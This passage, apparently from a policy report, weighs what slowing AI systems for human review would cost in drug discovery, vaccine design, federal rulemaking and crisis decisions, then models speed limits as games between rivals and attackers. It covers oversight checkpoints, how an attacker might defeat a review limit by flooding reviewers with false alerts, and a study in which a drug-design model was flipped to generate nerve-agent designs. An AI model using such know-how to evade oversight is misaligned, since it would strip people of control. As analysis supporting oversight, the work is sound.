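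*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. One program combined data from patients' tissue with published research and ranked possible targets. The highest-ranked was TNIK, a protein that nobody had studied as a target for treating this disease. A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in the protein, and chemists made and tested a selection of them. The first rounds produced molecules that blocked TNIK well, but liver tissue broke them down too quickly and they dissolved poorly. Further rounds of redesign fixed these problems.

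Insilico had a drug candidate about 18 months after it found the target. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time for this step at three to five years. The company began human testing 30 months after the project started, and a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers found no serious obstacle to continuing.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the phase 2a trial, a small, early form of phase 2, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. In the three drug groups, 72 to 83 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

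The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98 milliliters as an improvement over placebo, but it is the change from the patients' own starting point, and the difference between the groups was about 119 milliliters. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true difference between slightly below zero and about 250 milliliters, so the result is promising but can't establish that the drug works.

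Other drugs for the disease have failed after reaching patients. One showed early signs of improving lung function, but its developer stopped the trial over safety (Fierce Biotech, *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review*). In a phase 2 trial of another, patients on the drug lost more lung capacity in 12 weeks than those on placebo (Fierce Biotech, *Tvardi's STAT3 inhibitor flunks phase 2 IPF trial amid high dropout rates*). Designing the drugs faster would not have revealed either problem.

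Rentosertib's phase 2a trial took 14 months, although treatment lasted only 12 weeks. Recruiting patients took nine of those months. The first patient in phase 3 took the drug two years later, in September 2026. The phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks at 47 centers in China. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

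Insilico gave the drug to its first volunteer in November 2021, so the project must have begun around mid-2019. If the drug is approved in late 2029 or 2030, the project will have taken more than ten years, even though AI roughly halved the time needed to find a candidate.

### What a tenfold slowdown adds

Suppose the AI's computation takes five days of a ten-year program. Running the AI ten times slower would add 45 days, lengthening the program by about 1.2 percent. The same delay would lengthen a 14-year program by less than 1 percent.

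The calculation assumes that the computation runs only once, which understates the delay. Rentosertib needed several rounds of design and testing, and a throttle could delay each one. The calculation also assumes that everything else waits for the computation, which overstates the delay because laboratory staff often have other work to do in the meantime.

The table tests the result with invented but plausible numbers. In the second row, researchers need 15 rounds to find a candidate, and each round takes two days of computation and 30 days of laboratory work. The third row adds robots that cut the laboratory work to two days per round. In the last row, AI also takes over recruitment, data handling and other trial administration, reducing the time it takes from 600 days to 100.

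| Program | AI's time on the critical path | Total at full speed | Added by a tenfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computation | 5 days | 3,650 days | 45 days (1.2%) |
| 15 rounds of design | 30 days | 3,650 days | 270 days (7.4%) |
| 15 rounds with an automated laboratory | 30 days | 3,230 days | 270 days (8.4%) |
| The same, with AI running trials | 130 days | 2,730 days | 1,170 days (43%) |

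Repeated rounds make the delay six times as long. Even so, a throttled AI with an ordinary laboratory would find a candidate in about 25 months, sooner than the 2.5 to 4 years that Insilico gives as the industry average.

Automating the laboratory hardly changes the percentage for the whole program, because the trials still take years. It matters much more to the people doing the design work, whose 15 rounds would take 60 days at full speed and 330 days with the throttle.

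If AI ran the trials, throttling it would cancel all the time saved by automation. The throttled program would take 3,900 days, longer than the original program without robots or AI-run trials.

Companies are moving toward the last row unevenly. In a survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 1 percent in the laboratory. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports the survey and describes a service that Ginkgo Bioworks launched in March 2026. Scientists submit an experiment in plain language, an AI agent quotes a price, and automated equipment runs the experiment. If such services become common, AI could soon do much more of the work between one design and the next.

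Oversight rarely requires a tenfold slowdown. If a chemist spent a full day reviewing each of the 15 rounds of designs before the laboratory made them, the program would take 15 days (0.4 percent) longer. A two-second check by another AI model would add no measurable delay.

A slower system may also produce better results if it spends the extra time computing. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, found that about 40 percent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 2, compared with 29 percent in the BIO figures. The sample contained only ten molecules, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if AI could reliably raise the phase 2 rate that much, the share of drugs that get from phase 1 to approval would rise from 7.9 to 10.9 percent, and most companies would gladly wait 45 days for that increase.

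### More ideas than laboratories can test

A throttle does even less harm when the laboratory already has a backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. The scientists also wanted more help checking the AI's output.

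Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI was helping less in the laboratory. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI can propose large numbers of new drug molecules, but experiments remain slow and expensive, and scientists won't pay to test an idea without good reason to expect a result.

If a laboratory has enough untested molecules to keep it busy for three months, a new design can arrive 45 days late without leaving any equipment idle. The delay to the project may then be zero instead of 1.2 percent. The survey covered many sciences, so it can't show how often drug laboratories have such a backlog. The quarter of scientists whose backlog had shrunk might notice a throttle much sooner.

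A backlog of molecules also makes it more important to choose well among them. If AI ranks them, slowing the ranking could lead a laboratory to spend months on poor ones while a better one waits. An operator could avoid this by slowing the program that generates new molecules but not the one that ranks them.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that took two days to reach a hypothesis on which a team of scientists had spent most of a decade. At a tenth of the speed, it would have needed 20 days, still a tiny fraction of the team's time. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage because the scientists' years included experiments to prove the hypothesis, and AI has not yet made such experiments much faster.

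Many scientists already slow AI down by checking its work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of requests for help carrying out research, and more often when a request required more expertise. Requiring this follow-up for the most consequential requests might add little delay.

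### What a day is worth

The strongest objection to all these percentages is that they don't show how much a delay harms patients. Suppose a drug for pulmonary fibrosis would reach one in ten of the 5 million patients, and each year of treatment would add a month to a patient's life. If the drug arrives 45 days late, which lengthens the program by only 1.2 percent, patients lose a total of about 5,100 years of life.

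About 3 percent of projects at the design stage will succeed, so the expected loss from delaying one of them is about 150 years of life. During the regulator's review, when 91 percent succeed, the same delay would lose about 4,700. A company can therefore spend much more time checking a particular project at the design stage for the same expected loss. But a rule that slowed every project in the industry would also slow the successful ones, and patients would bear the full loss for each new drug.

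However, the rule would not necessarily reduce the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year, which is about 50. If every project ran 45 days late and the same number were in progress, approvals would continue at that rate, but at any time patients would be without about six drugs they would otherwise have had.

Delays also cost companies money. *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (2024), by Zachary Smith, Joseph DiMasi and Kenneth Getz, puts the average loss at about $500,000 in sales per day, and the direct cost of running a phase 2 or 3 trial at about $40,000 per day. At that rate, a 45-day delay to an average drug that succeeds would lose $22.5 million in sales. Sales vary widely between drugs. Keytruda, a cancer drug, brought in $29.5 billion in 2024, or about $80 million a day.

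These losses depend partly on when the delay occurs, because a patent generally lasts 20 years from filing. A delay after filing uses up protected time, although US law can restore up to five years lost to testing and review. A delay before filing also pushes back the patent's expiry, so the company starts selling later but keeps most of its time without competition.

However, a company that waits to file may lose the patent altogether, because patent offices generally favor the first applicant, even if a rival files for the same molecule only a day earlier. If the rival is equally likely to file at any time in the two years after the company's planned filing date, a 45-day delay gives the rival a 6 percent chance of filing first. This matters most for targets that many companies are pursuing. TNIK had attracted little interest as a target for lung fibrosis, so Insilico probably had more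 time.

Patients lose much less than the company when a rival wins the patent, since the rival can develop the drug instead. The value of filing first therefore depends largely on being faster than rivals, whereas patients benefit from an earlier cure whichever company develops it. Slowing the AI systems of all drug companies could delay treatment for every patient even if the companies still filed in the same order.

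### The Covid-19 vaccines

An epidemic makes both design and testing far more urgent. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's design two days later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
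| Making the first doses and preparing to test them | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Human trials, up to the application for emergency use | March 16 to November 30 | 259 |
| US regulator's review | November 30 to December 18 | 18 |

Design took 0.6 percent of the 342 days, and human trials took 76 percent. The companies and regulators saved time mainly by overlapping stages that normally follow one another, and by paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The final trial had about 30,000 participants, and researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo, a wait that faster computers could not have shortened. The first analysis, in November, used 95 cases.

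The design took only two days in January because researchers had already done much of the thinking, in years of research without such a deadline. In earlier work on a related coronavirus, they had learned how to hold the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, in the shape that best prepares the immune system.

If design had taken ten times as long, the vaccine would have arrived 18 days later, a delay of about 5 percent. Oliver Watson, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, or 54,000 a day on average. If every vaccine had arrived 18 days later, nearly a million more people might have died. This estimate is crude because factories limited the early supply and the number of deaths prevented varied greatly from month to month. Even if it is several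 times too high, a delay that would barely matter in an ordinary drug program would have led to a very large number of deaths.

AI helped find one Covid-19 treatment. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, used its software to search for existing medicines that might work, and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib. Doctors already knew the drug's main risks, so it could skip the early stages of development. A large US trial still did not begin until May, and regulators authorized emergency use in November. The AI work took up a larger share of the development time than usual, but most of the nine months went into organizing and running trials.

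Delays in vaccine design may matter more in future epidemics. Governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. On that schedule, an 18-day delay in design would add 18 percent to the total time.

### Checking a design before anyone makes it

A molecule designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it, so a natural time for reviewers to intervene is before synthesis. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, shows why they might need to. The researchers changed a program that normally penalizes toxic molecules to reward them instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 designs that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX.

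Running that program ten times slower would have extended the work to two and a half days without making any of the designs less dangerous. Checking users' requests, and checking again before a laboratory makes the molecule, would address the danger more directly. These checks would take a small part of a design round, but they would not stop someone with a private copy of the program and a laboratory willing to skip the second one.

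Drug companies already require human approval later in the process. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance told R&D World that "nothing goes directly from a transformer model to an agency", meaning that a person reads every AI-written document before a regulator does. Each day of that review may delay a drug very likely to succeed, so it costs far more than a day spent on early designs. The review can still be worthwhile, because a serious error in an application could lead the regulator to ask for months of further work. Companies can reduce the delay by reviewing sections as the AI finishes them instead of waiting for the whole application.

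A day's review of early designs does little harm to an ordinary program, and often none if the laboratory has a backlog. A tenfold slowdown is harder to defend once design takes many rounds, and it would be very damaging if AI ran the trials. Even a short delay just before a patent filing can ruin a company with close rivals.

Delaying a vaccine's design during an epidemic harms everyone, but checking the design does not have to cause a delay. Moderna needed 63 days to make its first doses and prepare to test them. Reviewers could have examined the design during those days while production went ahead, as long as nobody received an injection until they had approved it. If they had found a fault, the company would have lost a batch of vaccine and the days spent making it.

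## Policy analysis and rule-making

Governments making rules wait mainly for people, rather than for experiments as drug developers do. A US federal rule usually takes years, and officials spend much of that time negotiating, reviewing drafts and hearing from those the rule will affect. AI's part of the work can therefore usually be delayed without much harm, though the officials in charge may still want it done in minutes.

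In policy work, AI mainly summarizes evidence, estimates a policy's effects, sorts public comments by topic, and drafts rules. For example, it could summarize several hundred studies of driver fatigue, then estimate how many crashes a limit on driving hours would prevent and what the limit would cost trucking companies. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury Department tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to analyze comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

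### The steps of a federal rule

Congress often writes laws in general terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details with rules, which have the force of law. An agency must generally publish a proposed rule, let the public comment on it, and consider the comments before it issues the final version. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews significant rules before the agency publishes the proposed version and again before it publishes the final one.

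In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules from start to publication. They took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Four rules from the Department of Transportation (DOT) averaged just over three years, and DOT officials estimated that about 18 months usually passed between the end of public comment and the final rule. The table uses these figures to divide a three-year rule into steps. We calculated the time for staff work by subtracting the other steps from the total.

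| Step | Time | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data, choosing an approach, writing the proposal | 13 months | Staff work and internal approval |
| First White House review | Up to 90 days | Executive order |
| Public comment | 60 days | Time for people to read the proposal and respond |
| Answering comments and revising | 15 months | Staff work and negotiation |
| Second White House review | Up to 90 days | Executive order |
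| Wait before a major rule takes effect | 60 days | Law |

A major rule is generally one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. The sample is small and old, but rule-making has not obviously become faster since. *Public Citizen*, a Safety+Health article on a study by the consumer group of that name, reports that economically significant rules completed in 2016 had taken an average of 3.8 years.

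If an AI draft took a day instead of an hour, the 38 months in the table would grow by less than a tenth of a percent. If staff asked for 30 new drafts and all other work stopped for each one, the delay would be 29 days, or 2.5 percent. AI might one day cut each period of staff work to a month. The whole process would then take a year, and the same 29 days would add 8 percent.

Even if staff work took no time, the two reviews, the comment period and the final wait could take ten months. Governments can shorten these steps. In October 2025, the White House set a normal limit of 28 days for its reviews of most rules that cut regulation, and 14 days for repeals of rules it considers plainly unlawful, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Cutting one review from 90 days to 28 saves about 65 times as much time as getting an AI draft in an hour instead of a day.

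The final 60 days give Congress a chance to reject a major rule before businesses spend money complying with it. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that for 119 of 462 major rules issued under President Biden, agencies allowed less than 60 days without claiming an exception. For 43 of those 119, they allowed less than 30. Confusion over when Congress had officially received a rule explains some of these cases.

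### Drafting a rule in 20 minutes

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that DOT planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted DOT to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, compared with about 13 months in the table. Zerzan said the department wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good, according to notes of the meeting.

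At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule on a topic from the audience, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

DOT's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so some staff feared that mistakes could lead to deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared Gemini to a high school intern and warned that "going fast and breaking things means people are going to get hurt." Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try such tools, but with a lot of skepticism. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America was especially worried because so many experts had left the government.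 Since Trump returned to office, DOT had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

Gemini's speed contributes very little to the 30-day goal. If the draft took a full day, the process would take 31 days, and the department would still save the weeks that a person might spend writing. Most of the time saved has to come from shortening the other steps, such as gathering data, estimating costs, and having engineers and lawyers check the text. Those steps are also the most likely to catch Gemini's mistakes.

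Officials can want speed for reasons unrelated to the value of any single rule. Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone," which suggests he wanted many rules. He also said that the president was very excited about the project and that DOT was leading the rest of the government, though one technology official in the administration dismissed the latter claim as marketing. Officials could therefore strongly resist a throttle even if it barely delayed a rule.

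By January, DOT had used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not published it. By August, several agencies were using or testing AI in rule-making, mainly to manage comments. But agencies don't reveal which rules they used AI to help write, as Dooling notes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether AI has sped up DOT's rule-making or made its rules worse.

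The secrecy also makes it hard to challenge the use of AI in court, where an agency must show that it reached a rule through reasoning. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

The government has already lost one case over a hasty use of AI, though it involved grants rather than rules. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether hundreds of humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The department adopted the answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026, a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. Slowing ChatGPT would not have helped, because the question itself discriminated against certain ideas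 and groups. To prevent the harm, a reviewer would have needed the authority to reject the question.

Some mistakes are much easier to catch, such as a made-up citation, which takes minutes to look up. In July, a federal judge in Michigan criticized the government for citing a nonexistent case that AI had apparently invented (Bublé (2026), in *Judge Warns Gov't Over Apparent AI-Hallucinated Citation*).

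### What reviewers and the public add

Delay can improve a rule if people use the time to examine it. White House reviewers examined 12 of the rules in GAO's 2009 sample, and ten were changed as a result. In four of the ten, the regulation itself changed, not just the accompanying explanation. One of the four now required makers of dietary supplements to keep samples for two years instead of three. The changes may not all have been improvements, since the reviewers also promote the president's priorities.

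The public can supply facts that the agency lacks. A small railway might point out that a required brake doesn't fit its older cars, which no AI model could provide if nobody had written it down. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies want this kind of technical information, and that the number of comments for or against a rule is a poor guide to public opinion.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major rules that agencies issued first and opened for comment afterwards. Agencies later reissued 52 of them in final form, and for 49 they documented how they had considered the comments. In one case, the Department of Education changed a rule on canceling the student loans of people with disabilities. Agencies can consider comments without acting on them, so the figure of 49 doesn't show how many rules improved.

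AI can also make comments less useful. Skerry reports in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, that Southern California's main air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. One person spending two minutes on each comment would need about 17 weeks to read them all. A program that took a second per comment would sort them in under six hours, or in less than three days at a tenth of that speed. Sorting comments is therefore a good use for a throttled system, provided that staff read the substantive ones themselves.

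Skerry argues that checking an AI-written rule and its evidence would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves. If so, a fast draft saves no time and slowing the AI does no harm. But the memo includes no measurements, and the answer probably differs between a routine update and a new safety standard.

Checking a rule can save time even if it rarely catches an error. If an agency needs two years to replace a rule that a court strikes down, a day of checking saves time on average as long as it lowers the chance of losing in court by more than 1 in 730. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reported that courts were repeatedly blocking the administration's proposals even as the White House told agencies to move faster.

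### The case for faster analysis

Slow rule-making can kill people. A US rule limiting workers' exposure to silica dust, which scars the lungs and causes cancer, took more than 19 years. The responsible agency estimated that the rule would eventually prevent more than 600 deaths a year, so each day of delay would mean one or two more deaths. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) argues that agencies should cut every source of delay they can without a significant loss of quality, and that anyone who wants to add another step should have to justify it. By that standard, anyone who wants to require AI systems to work slowly would have to justify the added delay.

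People who oppose a regulation can make the same argument for repealing it quickly, because a bad rule does harm every day it stays in force. According to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025), the acting head of the office that conducts White House reviews complained in the memo shortening them that the "ossification" of the process was holding back the administration's agenda.

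But writing can account for only a small part of the silica rule's 19 years. Many rules also wait a long time before anyone starts on them. GAO found in 2001 that the Federal Aviation Administration had taken at least five years to start on one in four of the rules Congress had told it to make. AI could help with such a backlog by freeing staff to start more rules. A system that took a day per draft would free nearly as much staff time as one that took an hour. AI can't help if the agency has other priorities. Skerry considers corporate and political opposition the largest obstacle to finishing rules.

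A presidential term also sets a deadline. When the White House changes parties, the new administration usually asks agencies to postpone rules that have not yet taken effect. An agency that began a major rule on the first day of a four-year term and took 3.8 years would publish it with 73 days left. After the 60-day wait, it would have 13 days of slack, enough for a day's delay to an AI draft but not for the 29 days of repeated drafting. Outgoing administrations do hurry, and GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2018) found that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations published roughly 2.5 times as many economically significant rules in their final months as in comparable periods.

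Legislators often face much shorter deadlines. Suppose an amendment appears at noon and the vote is at six. If AI analyzes it in an hour and a specialist needs two hours to check the result, the advice arrives with three hours to spare. If the AI takes a day, the advice comes too late for the vote. At a 2026 hearing described by the Committee on House Administration, Representative Laurel Lee said that members must increasingly answer constituents' questions in real time. The Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, analyze legislative data for Congress's research service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

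### Decisions in a crisis

Policy advice can become time-critical in a bank run or an epidemic. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. By Sunday evening, before markets reopened, they had decided to protect all its deposits. They could have spent an hour checking an AI analysis that weekend, but a day's delay would have used up much of the time they had. Deposit insurance, a kind of pre-authorized action, already covered up to $250,000 per customer, so that part of the response needed no new decision. Protecting larger deposits required the approval of several senior officials.

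Early in an epidemic, the harm from delay can grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, there are 26 percent more of them when a measure starts a day late, and five times as many when it starts a week late. A delay of an hour adds only about 1 percent, so even in an epidemic officials usually have time for a short check.

The law lets agencies skip advance public comment when they have good cause, such as an emergency. On March 27, 2020, Congress created a loan program to help small businesses keep paying their staff during the Covid-19 pandemic, and directed the Small Business Administration to issue the program's rules without the usual notice. Lending began a week later. One extra day for an AI draft would have made that week 14 percent longer.

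In their haste to respond to Covid-19, agencies issued 55 major rules without first proposing them. Only 33 percent of these reported their expected economic effects, compared with 93 percent of similar rules both before and after the emergency. AI could help most with the analysis that agencies skip in an emergency. Even if a throttled system took a day to estimate a rule's effects, that estimate would be better than none, and the agency could issue the rule first and publish the estimate the next day.

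Issuing a rule before hearing from the public works well only if the agency reviews it afterward. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116 rules they issued this way, but never followed up 64 of them with a final rule. Some of the 64 were temporary measures that may not have needed one. For the others, an expiry date in the emergency rule would give the agency a reason to finish the review.

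## How competition and attack erode a speed limit

A drug company can estimate what it loses by slowing its AI, because a disease doesn't speed up in response, but a trading firm or an army can't, because its loss depends on what its rivals and enemies do. A simple two-player game shows when such a firm or army can keep a speed limit.

### A game between slow and fast

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 10. Each can slow its AI so that people check important actions, or run it at full speed. If both choose the same speed, each can expect half the prize. If only one runs at full speed, it can expect 9 and the other 1. An AI at full speed also makes unchecked mistakes, which reduce its operator's payoff by 2 on average. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the first rival's listed first.

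| | Two rivals | Defender and attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| First slow, second fast | 1, 7 | 1, 9 |
| First fast, second slow | 7, 1 | 7, 1 |
| Both fast | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |

Each rival gets a payoff of 5 if both run slowly and 3 if both run fast. But each gains 2 by running fast whatever the other does, so both run fast. Budish and colleagues described the same prisoner's dilemma among trading firms.

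The advantage from speed, g, is 4 here, and the harm from mistakes, h, is 2. Each side gains by running fast whenever g is greater than h. If h were more than 4, each side would slow down for its own sake, without an agreement. Much of the argument about military AI is a disagreement over how large g and h really are.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI development. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A laboratory that paused by itself could lose years of work while the others carried on.

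In the table's last column, the second side is an attacker trying to take something from the first, such as a customer database. The only difference is that the attacker's mistakes do not harm it, because they damage other people's computers. The attacker gets 5 whether both sides are slow or both are fast, so it gains nothing from a mutual limit, and it can get 9 by breaking one. A defender who slows down alone drops from 3 to 1.

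The defender can still delay the attacker, for example with the account locks and transfer approvals that Lohn suggests. It can also slow its own AI on tasks where the attacker can't exploit the delay, such as deciding when to reconnect an isolated laptop. But it can't negotiate a slower pace with the attacker, who may target a predictable limit, for instance by flooding reviewers with false alerts.

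### What makes a limit hold

An authority with power over both rivals can make the delay unavoidable, as an exchange does when it routes every order through the same coil of cable. It can also punish cheating. A rival gains 2 by running fast, so a fine of 5 deters it if inspectors catch more than 40 percent of cheats. The attacker gains 4, so authorities would have to collect the same fine more than 80 percent of the time, which would be hard to do with criminals in another country.

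Without an authority, verification helps only if each side can respond to what it sees. In a single round, a side that knows its rival is slow still does better by running fast, because it gets 7 instead of 5. But if each side could notice a change at once and match it, speeding up would yield only 3, less than the 5 from staying slow, so neither would have a reason to do it.

Meeting repeatedly has a similar effect. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that each rival stays slow until it sees the other run fast, then runs fast for good. A cheat gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Staying slow is at least as good if δ is 50 percent or more. If a rival needs m rounds to notice the cheating, the condition becomes

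δ^m ≥ 1/2.

If cheating goes undetected for ten rounds, δ has to be at least 93 percent. Repetition therefore protects routine peacetime behavior much better than behavior in a war that one battle might decide. It does not restrain the attacker, who gets 5 when both sides are slow and 5 when both are fast, so the intended punishment of mutual speed leaves the attacker no worse off.

Discovery alone can also punish a team that cheats, if customers or partners then abandon it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams share a market worth b in each round. A safe team pays c for its precautions. An unsafe team works s times as fast but earns nothing if it is found out, which happens with probability p. With two teams, an unsafe team facing a safe rival earns (1 − p)sb/(1 + s) on average, while a safe team facing the same rival earns b/2 − c. If b is 10, c is 1 and s is 1.5, these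 earnings are 6(1 − p) and 4, so being unsafe earns more only if the chance of discovery is below a third. Against an unsafe rival, the chance must be below about 18 percent, because a safe team takes the whole market when its rival is found out.

People in a race may not act more safely when the risk rises. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 172 pairs of participants race each other. In each round, the safe option moved a player one step forward. The unsafe option moved the player one and a half steps and paid more at once, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference to how often people took the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk.

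Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original hypotheses had failed, so they need replication. If the patterns are real, the side that thinks it is losing is the most likely to break a speed limit, and warnings about accidents may do little to stop it.

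### The race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known formal model of an AI race concerns who builds a powerful system first, not how fast anyone runs it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at the maximum enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

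Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. The same reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain εse/μ equal to the loss ε/n gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because ability then decides the race and skimping on precautions gains little.

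Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas with μ set to 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk, no information | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
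| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows where it or its rivals stand, because then none can tell when cutting precautions would decide the outcome. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

The model leaves out much that matters for a speed limit, because it assumes a single race in which one winner takes everything and nobody can sign or enforce an agreement. It also assumes that any safety a team gives up brings it closer to winning, though precautions can save time by preventing rework. But the result about information is a useful warning for anyone designing inspections. Inspectors should check whether a rival is keeping to the limit while revealing as little as possible about how capable its systems are.

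### An arms race in speed

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that countries might automate more and more of their military operations only to keep up with one another. He quoted Robert Work, who had asked as deputy defense secretary how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. When one country tries to make itself safer by reacting faster, it makes the others less safe, so they speed up too, which political scientists call a security dilemma.

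If all sides speed up equally, none gains an advantage, but people have less control over the fighting. Military forces could act faster than their own leaders could give orders, which would make a war harder to contain and end. Chinese scholars have used the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat outpaces human decisions.

Scharre compares this to the stock market, where programs reacting to one another have caused flash crashes. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) called the military equivalent a "flash war". Exchanges can halt trading because every trader has to obey them, but no such authority exists over countries at war. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a speed limit on warfare was an appealing idea but that he didn't know how to make it work in practice.

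Suppose that when both rivals run fast, their systems may start a flash war that neither side wants, and that this risk lowers each side's average result from 3 to 0. A side facing a fast rival now does better by being slow, getting 1 instead of 0, but a side facing a slow rival still does better by being fast, getting 7. Game theorists call this game chicken. Each side wants the other to back down, and one way to force this is to be the first to publicly hand control to machines. Fear of a flash war can therefore encourage restraint, but also a race to automate first.

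The analogy between a flash crash and a flash war is limited because nobody can undo a missile strike the way exchanges can cancel the worst trades after a crash. That makes a flash war much worse, but it also gives commanders a much stronger reason to prevent one.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. He describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't reliably do what people intend.

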